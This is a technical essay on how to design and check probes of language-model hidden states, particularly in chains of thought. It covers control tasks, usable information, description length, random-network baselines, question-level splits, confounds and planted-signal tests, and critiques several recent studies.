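Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A probe's score therefore has to be interpreted alongside its capacity, the range of functions it can learn. Most tests of whether a probe has learned the task itself come from work on grammar, where probes predict whether a word is a noun or a verb, and they need some changes to work on chains of thought.

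### The text already holds the information

The obvious question to ask about a hidden state is how much information it holds about a label. Information theory measures this as

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state $R$.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's states $R$ hold exactly as much information about the label $Y$ as the text $S$ does, provided no two texts produce the same states. The model computes its states from the text, and processing can lose information but never add any, so $I(Y;R) \leq I(Y;S)$. Under that condition, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the states, so the two quantities are equal. (The proof ignores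 rounding, which could in principle give two texts the same states.) The result holds at every layer, and even in an untrained network, under the same condition.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because any probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They consider it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. But they also accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would tell researchers something about language but not about the representation. Representations can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers define this ease more carefully.

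In their own experiments, they trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either the states of the language model BERT or fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. BERT's states depend on the whole sentence, so in theory they can't hold less information than the word alone. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the languages BERT did slightly worse than fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. With a finite training set, the probes weren't close enough to perfect to measure how much information the states and vectors held.

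### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make ease of extraction part of the definition. (They are a different team from the one behind Tele-Lens.) They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readers, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best reader in that family:

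$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ after receiving the input $x$. Usable information is the improvement over the best reader that receives no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

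If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of readers, computation can create usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

The Parity task from the Tele-Lens experiments is a simple example. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is +1 if the count was even before the current digit and −1 if it was odd. Another is −1 if the current digit is the one being counted and +1 otherwise. The new count is even exactly when the product of the two is +1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe gets 0 bits about whether the new count is even, while a probe that can multiply gets 1 bit. If the next layer stores the product in its own coordinate, the linear probe also gets 1 bit.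 That layer has no new information, but it has done the multiplication, and only the linear probe's score changes.

Arguably, no family of probes is the right one. Linear probes are popular because their results are easy to interpret, but a language model's layers aren't linear, so the model may be able to use information that a linear probe can't. For example, when Sun and colleagues probed for digits, a circular probe succeeded where a linear one failed. Measuring usable information doesn't settle which family to choose, but it makes the choice explicit, so we say "a linear probe can extract the total from the state" rather than "the state encodes the total".

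Larger families also need more data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ independent examples. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and is larger for more flexible families. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which counts only what a reader can use beyond what another variable already provides. For a chain of thought, that variable could be the step number or a set of text features.

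### Arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang test capacity more directly, with a control task. They took a part-of-speech task with 45 tags and assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag. Every occurrence of "run" might be tagged as an adjective, for instance. The random tags follow no rule, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 0.90 on the real tags and 0.75 on the random tags has a selectivity of 0.15.

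They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task (97.3% against 97.2%) but more than 21 points higher on the arbitrary one, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a probe during training, didn't help, as the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity was 4.1 with it.

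Low selectivity shows only that the probe may have reached its score by memorising. A probe that could memorise arbitrary labels may not have needed to on the real task, where an easier rule was available. A selectivity of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that the hidden states account for 15 points of the score and the probe for the other 75.

Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They add that the ideal probe for a control task, which uses random labels, would be a lookup table, and this makes control tasks an odd standard of comparison for natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested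 the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels, which control tasks rely on.

Hewitt and Liang's own results give a reason to doubt that assumption. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Its accuracy on arbitrary tags must therefore have fallen from 71.2% to 65.2%, although the type of probe was the same. The word is apparently harder to identify from the second layer. Selectivity thus depends on the representation as well as the probe, and it is most useful as a warning that a probe can memorise too much.

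High selectivity also doesn't rule out a shortcut. In Klein's restaurant reviews, a "service" probe that partly detects the opinion of the food would probably have high selectivity, because detecting that opinion wouldn't help it predict random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the target.

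### How many examples the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels, while Bob has only the states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The two have agreed on a type of probe and a way to train it. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, and both train a probe on them. They use its predictions to compress the next block of labels, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

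$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. This is the online code length. It is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

For example, 1,000 yes/no labels might be sent in four blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block always takes 100 bits. If the label has a simple relation to the states, the later blocks might need 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 40 + 60 + 120 = 320 bits. If the probe has to learn a complicated rule, they might need 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 bits per label, for a total of 740 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 examples.

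Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Code, real tags | Code, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, because each word has a fixed vector there, which makes memorising easy. The code was still much longer for the arbitrary tags. Of the ten probe designs tried at this layer, eight were more accurate on the arbitrary tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real ones.

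Code length partly provides the measure of ease that Pimentel and colleagues asked for. Code lengths are comparable only if the type of probe, the training method and the block sizes stay fixed, and the order of the examples can matter too. A short code shows only that the states and labels have a simple relation, and a shortcut can be just as simple as the intended quantity.

### The same test on an untrained model

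Researchers can also test what a probe can do by itself by giving it states from an untrained network. They keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones, run the same texts through the network and train the same kind of probe. Alain and Bengio found, using handwritten digits, that random layers can make a probe more accurate. Pandey and colleagues used an untrained model to check their curvature results.

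In another of Voita and Titov's experiments, a part-of-speech probe scored 91.3% on ELMo's word vectors alone, 95.7% when the layers above them had random weights, and 97.8% on the trained first layer. Two thirds of the improvement therefore needed no training of those layers, presumably because even random layers mix in information about neighbouring words. The code lengths differed more clearly, at 462,000 bits for word vectors, 294,000 for random layers and 192,000 for trained ones.

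*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers hope that the features correspond to concepts. To check, they have a language model describe each feature from examples, then test whether the description identifies the tokens on which the feature is active.

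Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. When the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, scores dropped to near chance. A random network can therefore produce features that are easy to describe, as long as each token always has the same input vector.

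Heap and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the trained models' features are meaningless. Features from random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens, while features from later layers of trained models were active on a wider range. The description score didn't reflect this difference. A feature that is active only on the word "wait" is easy to describe, and it would look interpretable in a chain of thought whether or not the model had learned anything about revising its reasoning.

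*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader case for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for how many it ran.

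The paper used a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews to get a similar result from a language model. It averaged the hidden states over each sentence and tested whether their principal components correlated with whether the opinion was positive or negative. At the usual significance threshold, 5% of tests succeed by chance, so 600 tests across many layers and components would give about 30 apparent findings. According to the paper, these should disappear after a standard correction for multiple tests.

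A probe on the same states also predicted the opinion better than chance, and this needn't be a statistical accident. A random network still preserves information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" help predict the opinion. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network has computed an opinion. The paper calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. It reports that testing probes against randomised networks removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

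Beating an untrained model is a low bar, as the paper itself says. It shows that training made the target easier to extract, but the trained model could simply represent topics or sentence types better, without having worked out the answer. Partly trained models are a more demanding comparison. For a reasoning model, a natural choice is the same model before its reasoning training, with both versions processing the same chains of thought. Researchers also have to decide whether a randomized baseline keeps the trained word vectors. Voita and Titov kept them, so their baseline had learned something about individual words, while Heap and colleagues tested randomized copies both with and without them.

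### One question, hundreds of states

A dataset of hidden states from chains of thought looks much larger than it is. Suppose researchers sample one solution to each of 100 questions and record 200 states per solution. They have 20,000 states but only 100 labels if the label is whether the final answer is correct.

If they assign states to the training and test sets at random, with 80% for training, each test state has about 160 states from the same solution in the training set, all with the same label. A probe can do well by recognising the question and repeating its label. Imagine a probe that would be right 65% of the time on new questions. If it recognises the question for 90% of the test states, and does no better than usual on the rest, its accuracy is

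$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.965.$$

These invented numbers show how a weak signal can look almost perfect. The same probe would still score 95% if the states held no information about correctness and half the solutions were correct.

A linear probe can also memorise solutions. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, it can separate up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special way. If the states of each solution lie close together, the probe can easily memorise 100 solutions.

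The remedy, as for answer probes, is to split the data by question. Repeated attempts at a question and rewordings of it have to stay on the same side of the split. If the questions come from a template, such as library problems with different numbers, researchers should also test the probe on templates it hasn't seen. They should choose the layer, the size of the probe and its training settings without using the test questions.

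The margin of error also depends on the number of questions. If the probe is right or wrong about a whole solution at once, 20 test questions and an accuracy of 65% give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/20}$, or about 11 percentage points. Treating the 4,000 test states as independent would give 0.75 points. The true standard error usually lies between the two, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole questions.

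### Controls for a chain of thought

Shuffling labels is the simplest check on the whole procedure. Researchers reassign the labels between questions, keeping all the labels of one solution together, then retrain the probe and score it on unseen questions. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on average would mean that something is leaking from the training set to the test set. If they repeat this $B$ times and $k$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

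$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

Twenty shuffles are enough to get below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

Like the random-label control in *Reasoning Theater*, this check doesn't measure the probe's capacity, because no probe can predict random labels for unseen questions. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in training and test sentences. A control for chains of thought also needs something that recurs across questions.

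In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use a state's position in the chain of thought to check what a probe has learned. They had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answer 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and commonsense. They patched each state from a chain of thought into a run where the model answered the same question directly, and recorded whether that answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict from the state alone whether the answer would be correct. Patches from early positions succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might predict well just by detecting how far along the chain a state is.

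They split the data by question and trained two control probes. They trained one to predict a random label assigned to each position. They trained the other on real labels shuffled among different questions' states at the same position, so it could learn only how often patches succeed there. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the random position labels and 0.552 on the shuffled ones. The results for Qwen were similar (0.796, 0.599 and 0.532), though on one task, judging causes, its probe scored 0.524, slightly below the first control.

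This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but they may still detect easy questions, because neither control preserves the differences between questions in how often patches succeed. Computing the AUROC within each question, or shuffling labels only within questions, would show how much of the score depends on these differences.

One way to test whether a probe does arithmetic by itself is to train another probe to predict a result that the model has no reason to compute. At the second equals sign of the library solution, the model needs 165 − 30 = 135. A second probe of the same design could be trained to predict 165 + 30 = 195 from the same states. If the probes were calculating their answers from the two numbers, they should learn both targets about equally well. If 135 is much easier to predict on unseen problems, the model has probably done some of the arithmetic.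 The comparison is imperfect because the model may compute results it doesn't use, and the digits of a sum may be easier or harder to learn than those of a difference. Repeating the test on problems that require the sum, with the difference as the unneeded result, would help with the second problem.

Researchers can also train probes of several sizes and plot their scores on unseen questions, for both the real target and a control. If a linear probe does as well as a large one, the target is easy to extract. If only a large probe succeeds, and it needs many training questions, it may be doing the computation itself. The online code length summarises this need for training data in one number, provided that each block consists of whole questions. If the blocks were individual tokens, earlier blocks would reveal the label of every solution already started, which would shorten the code even if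 the states didn't encode the target. A low score at every size is harder to interpret, unless the researchers have planted a signal of known strength in the states and confirmed that their probes can find it.

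## Testing whether the probe reads format, visible text or the next word

A probe can be small, selective and accurate on new questions and still detect the wrong property. Suppose researchers want to know when a model is checking its work, and in their training data the model nearly always writes "Check:" first. A probe that detects this word will score well. The model does represent the word and the probe reads it correctly, so the researchers' only mistake is to treat the probe's output as a measure of checking.

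Neuroscientists who decode brain scans have the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that isn't of primary interest, correlates with the target and is encoded in the data. Their main example is a classifier that predicts people's gender from brain scans. Men have about 15% more intracranial volume on average, so the classifier may be using overall size when the researchers want to learn about particular regions. This matters less when the goal is only accurate prediction, as with a probe that decides when to stop a chain of thought.

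Three likely confounds in work on reasoning are the format of the question, the text the model has already written, and the word it is about to write.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents these three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0, a logic test, for deduction; ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction; and αNLI, where the model chooses the better explanation for two observations, for abduction. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, a linear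 probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

A probe for the dataset also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels differ only in name. To try to remove the effect of format, the team used a regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They then subtracted the prediction and retrained the probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely due to format and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

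The second part doesn't follow. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so removing the dataset also removes the type of reasoning. Suppose the model had a coordinate that was exactly 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. A regression that knows the dataset predicts this coordinate perfectly, and the subtraction leaves 0 for every question. In general, with $\bar{h}_{c(i)}$ as the average state in question $i$'s dataset, the regression leaves roughly

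$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{c(i)},$$

which averages zero in each dataset. (The other two variables change individual residuals but not these averages. The team used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates a little, so the averages are only approximately zero.)

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from hidden states, proves that if all classes have the same average state, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores the state. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training loss. The proof replaces each state with its class average, which can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then has the same input for every class. The linear probe was therefore bound to fall to chance on these residuals, whether or not the model represents types of reasoning.

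The theorem covers only linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear ones may still recover the label, and that AUROC can differ from chance even for a linear score, because it measures ranking rather than convex loss. But if a nonlinear probe succeeded on these residuals, it could still be detecting either the dataset or the type of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues concede in their limitations that regressing out the dataset may have removed genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the length, but didn't try this. They repeated the original test on the two datasets with four options, and the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options isn't the only cue. The 33.3% they report for a classifier that used only the number of options looks wrong. It should score about 66.7%, because it can recognise every two-option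 αNLI question and guess between the other two datasets.

Their causal test is also weak. They shifted the model's states from the average for one type of reasoning towards the average for another, on at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for shifts in 20 random directions. On 15 questions, that is a difference of about one answer. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, giving a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. The result is no evidence that the direction matters, though a test this small could easily have missed a real effect.

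The experiment shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence for separate representations of reasoning types when each type comes from its own dataset. To test for such representations, researchers need data in which the dataset and the type of reasoning don't coincide, such as several types of question from one source, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a similar case more carefully. One of its probes predicts whether a question falls before or after a cutoff date. The question's category is the same as this label, so the paper leaves category out of the baselines for that probe. Baselines using only text features reach 94% to 95% accuracy, and the probe reaches 98%. The paper treats this result as a check on its data, not as evidence about the model's internals.

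### Crossing the format with the label

Researchers can also build a dataset in which format and label vary independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for it on benchmark questions and real users' prompts, which also differ in layout. Devbunova added users' prompts that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a benchmark of dialogues. The table shows how often linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation:

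| Prompts | Trained on the first two kinds | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Devbunova matched the first two kinds of prompt for length, and rewriting users' prompts in a formal tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. The usual training therefore seems to produce a probe that detects layout.

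Devbunova takes the last column as evidence that a probe can learn the real distinction once layout no longer predicts the label, since mixing the formats should leave only the context to learn from. But the evaluation prompts still come from benchmarks and the others from a collection of user conversations, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. It classified every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, although these lines give little sign that they belong to a test. It also classified no prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, even though those prompts were written to test models. The 94.5% is debatable too, because a user's question rewritten with four answer options looks like a test question regardless of who first asked it.

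If new data aren't available, researchers can discard examples until the confound and the label no longer correlate. Snoek and colleagues found that this tends to remove the examples that are hardest to classify, so accuracy on the rest is too high. In their tests, regressing the confound out of the whole dataset made accuracy too low, sometimes below chance. Repeating the regression within each round of cross-validation, using only the training data, removed this bias. Regression can't help when the confound and the label are identical.

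### What the text already gives away

A model often writes down what it is doing, so a probe for a kind of reasoning may be reading the description. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested this for eight operations in mathematical solutions, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled passages in the chains of thought, and its label matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. The team then compared probes on the passages' hidden states with classifiers that had only the passage's position or its words. The average AUROC over the eight operations was:

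| Model | Position | Words | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probe also scored 0.919 on Qwen3-8B when the team tested it only on passages containing words typical of a different operation. A probe that relied on a few telltale words should have done badly there.

This is good evidence that the hidden states distinguish the operations better than word counts do. But word counts ignore word order and everything before the passage, while the hidden states can reflect both. GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text, so a good enough reader could recover them from the text. The probe may therefore show only that the model recognises a sentence as a deduction, without showing that the model is making one.

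*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses a stronger text baseline. It trains probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tests them on 220 requests with misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes identified the capability in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or on a separate embedding model. The embedding model captures some word order and meaning, so the comparison leaves fewer alternative explanations for the probes' advantage. A full language model given the same text would be a harder baseline to beat.

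Text filtering removes cases where the text reveals the label. Researchers can cut each chain of thought before the label first appears, as Kirin did for answers. They can also ask a language model to infer the label from the text and keep only the examples where it fails. They then need a different text reader for the baseline, because the first model will score low on examples chosen because it got them wrong. The filter has to cover the question and all the text before the chosen token, because any of it can affect the hidden state.

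Deleting telltale words is a less reliable test, because it changes the input as well as removing the cue. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious requests had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 on several models once the most predictive words were deleted. The paper describes the probes as sophisticated keyword counters. They did depend on those words, but a score below 0.10 is far worse than chance. The probes usually ranked harmless requests above malicious ones, so they could still detect a difference between the edited requests. Perhaps the deletions made malicious requests look unusually harmless.

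### Nearby words in a verbalizer's answer

Verbalizers need the same checks. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10. Jo then applied Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle to the states just before the recommendation and asked it whether the model was going to say walk or drive. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses. On unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it answered "walk" in 4 of 23 cases with a clear answer.

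The reasoning before the recommendation uses both words often, so the oracle's answers might have reflected those words. Jo sorted 110 readings by the five tokens whose states the oracle received. The oracle answered "walk" in 2 of the 8 cases where those tokens included "walk" and in 64 of the 102 where they didn't. It answered "walk" in 5 of the 8 cases where the tokens included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". Words within 25 tokens on either side had more influence. The oracle answered "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where, of the two words, only "walk" appeared in that window.

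These results make simple copying from the five tokens unlikely, but the oracle could still be recovering the question from the hidden states and answering it itself. The oracle is a version of Qwen3-8B, so it would probably recommend walking too. In the six responses that ended with driving, the oracle still answered "walk" five times. Jo suggests that the model leaned towards walking and switched to driving late. An oracle answering the question itself would give the same result, so comparing against unrelated prompts is too weak a test. A stronger test would keep the question fixed and use versions of the model that give different answers.

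Jo's positive control, a test where the correct reading is known, gave the oracle states that included those of the recommendation itself, so the recommendation should have been easy to name. The oracle named walking in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question about what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walk and drive. Without this control, the oracle's failure on the open question could have looked like evidence that the model had no answer yet.

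### Two probes at the same token

A language model predicts the next token from its hidden states, so just before it names a candidate answer, those states must contain information about that candidate. In the library example, the probe that outputs 135 at the second equals sign may be detecting the number the model is about to write rather than a running total.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon tested whether a probe was reading the next word by fitting two probes at the same token, one for the candidate the model was about to name and one for its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which all candidates appear in the same role, so no surface feature identifies the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles. In the correct solutions, they looked for places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not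 yet named the right one, so that the next candidate named always differed from the final answer.

Both probes had the same form. With $x$ as the hidden state and $a_k$ as an embedding of candidate $k$, the score is

$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k),$$

where $U$ and $V$ each reduce a vector to four numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives the probe only 20,480 adjustable values.

The two targets have different nulls. If a puzzle has $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct one would score $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtracted each null from the corresponding accuracy and compared the results. For Qwen3.5-4B, the gap is

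$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 \approx 0.70.$$

The paper gives it as 0.696, with a confidence interval from 0.648 to 0.744. The other main results were similar:

| Model and task | Places tested | Next mention (null) | Final answer (null) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
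| Qwen3.5-4B, BIG-Bench Hard | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

(The BIG-Bench Hard questions are published logic puzzles. Only 61 places there met the original condition, so the team also used places where the model had already named the correct answer.)

The probe could decode the final answer only near the conclusion. Its accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. An average over such positions could look like evidence of a decision when it mostly reflects a few states just before the answer appears. The final layer's role in choosing the next token doesn't explain this, because at layer 20 of 32 the next mention was already decodable with 0.906 accuracy and the final answer with only 0.212.

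However, the probes don't show that the final answer is absent before a wrong candidate. The team required accuracy at least three standard errors above the null, or about 0.248 for 353 puzzles. Llama's 0.240 is about 2.1 standard errors above its null and would pass a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level. In a larger set of 883 places for Qwen3.5-4B, which included some after the correct answer had appeared, 0.232 was enough to pass. All of these results may reflect a weak signal for the final answer.

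The experiment also doesn't show what ordinary answer probes read. Han and colleagues trained a separate probe for each target, which shows how well a small probe can extract each one. A more direct test would be to train an answer probe on positions throughout the chain of thought, as other teams do, and then apply it just before the model mentions a wrong candidate. If the probe tends to output that candidate, it has learned to detect which candidate will be mentioned next.

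### Planting a signal

A low score might mean that the probe can't detect an answer even when one is there. Han and colleagues tested this by planting a known signal, adding the correct candidate's embedding to every hidden state at several strengths and training the probe again. Its accuracy for the final answer was:

| Strength of the planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 0.867 |
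| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |

On DecisionDepth, the probe could detect a planted signal at a tenth of full strength. Any natural signal of the same form is probably weaker than that, and for Qwen3.5-4B weaker than the smallest planted signal. On BIG-Bench Hard, the probe failed to detect the planted signal at a tenth of full strength (0.177 against a null of 0.173), so its low score for the final answer there is less informative.

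The planted signal lies along one direction, chosen because it suits the probe. A model may encode its answer in another form, such as the circle from which Sun and colleagues read digits. Detecting the planted signal shows that the procedure can work, but it doesn't show how strong a signal in another form could be and still go undetected.

As a second control, the team trained four probes of different sizes, the largest with 6.3 million adjustable values, to predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959 as the probes got larger. On new puzzles it stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the null of 0.176, so the larger probes only memorised more. This makes it less likely that the answer was available before the reasoning began, but the control didn't test whether a larger probe could find it just before a wrong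 candidate.

Planting a signal can also show that a test doesn't work before anyone interprets its result. On MMLU, the team first tried to find the final answer at the prompt using embeddings of the options' text, but these were too similar, and the probe missed the planted signal. They replaced the embeddings with four fixed codes for the option positions. The probe then recovered the planted answer with 0.882 accuracy at a tenth of full strength, but recovered the natural answer with only 0.266 accuracy, where chance is 0.25. This is compatible with the early answers reported in *Reasoning Theater*, which used other models and much more flexible probes.

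### Where the final answer dominates

On a different task, the result reversed. Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason about MMLU questions and used an attention probe over the whole text so far. They tested every position where the next option letter the model would mention differed from its final answer. At layer 22, over 467 questions, accuracy was 0.230 above the baseline for predicting the next letter mentioned and 0.628 above it for predicting the final answer. The difference was −0.398 (interval −0.459 to −0.336), and layer 31 gave almost the same result.

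The probe usually followed the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer at 79.8% of positions and the correct answer at 11.5%. A probe that worked out the answers independently, or detected only the correct option, would have given the correct answer more often and the model's answer less often. The probe also wasn't just copying the last letter mentioned, since that would raise accuracy over the baseline by only 17.5 percentage points.

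The probe could also decode the final answer before the model had mentioned any option letter, with accuracy 0.402 above the baseline. This is strong evidence that the probe wasn't just reading the next letter, but the text could still have revealed the answer. A model can write that mitochondria produce energy long before it writes that the answer is C. Excluding positions where the text already names the content of an option would test this.

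The size of the difference is hard to interpret. The final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought, so the probe can be right everywhere by identifying one letter. The next mention keeps changing, so even a predictor that knew the best single letter for each question would be right at only 57.7% of positions. Dividing each improvement over baseline by the largest improvement possible still leaves the final answer ahead (0.868, versus 0.324 for the next mention), but it doesn't make the tasks equally easy.

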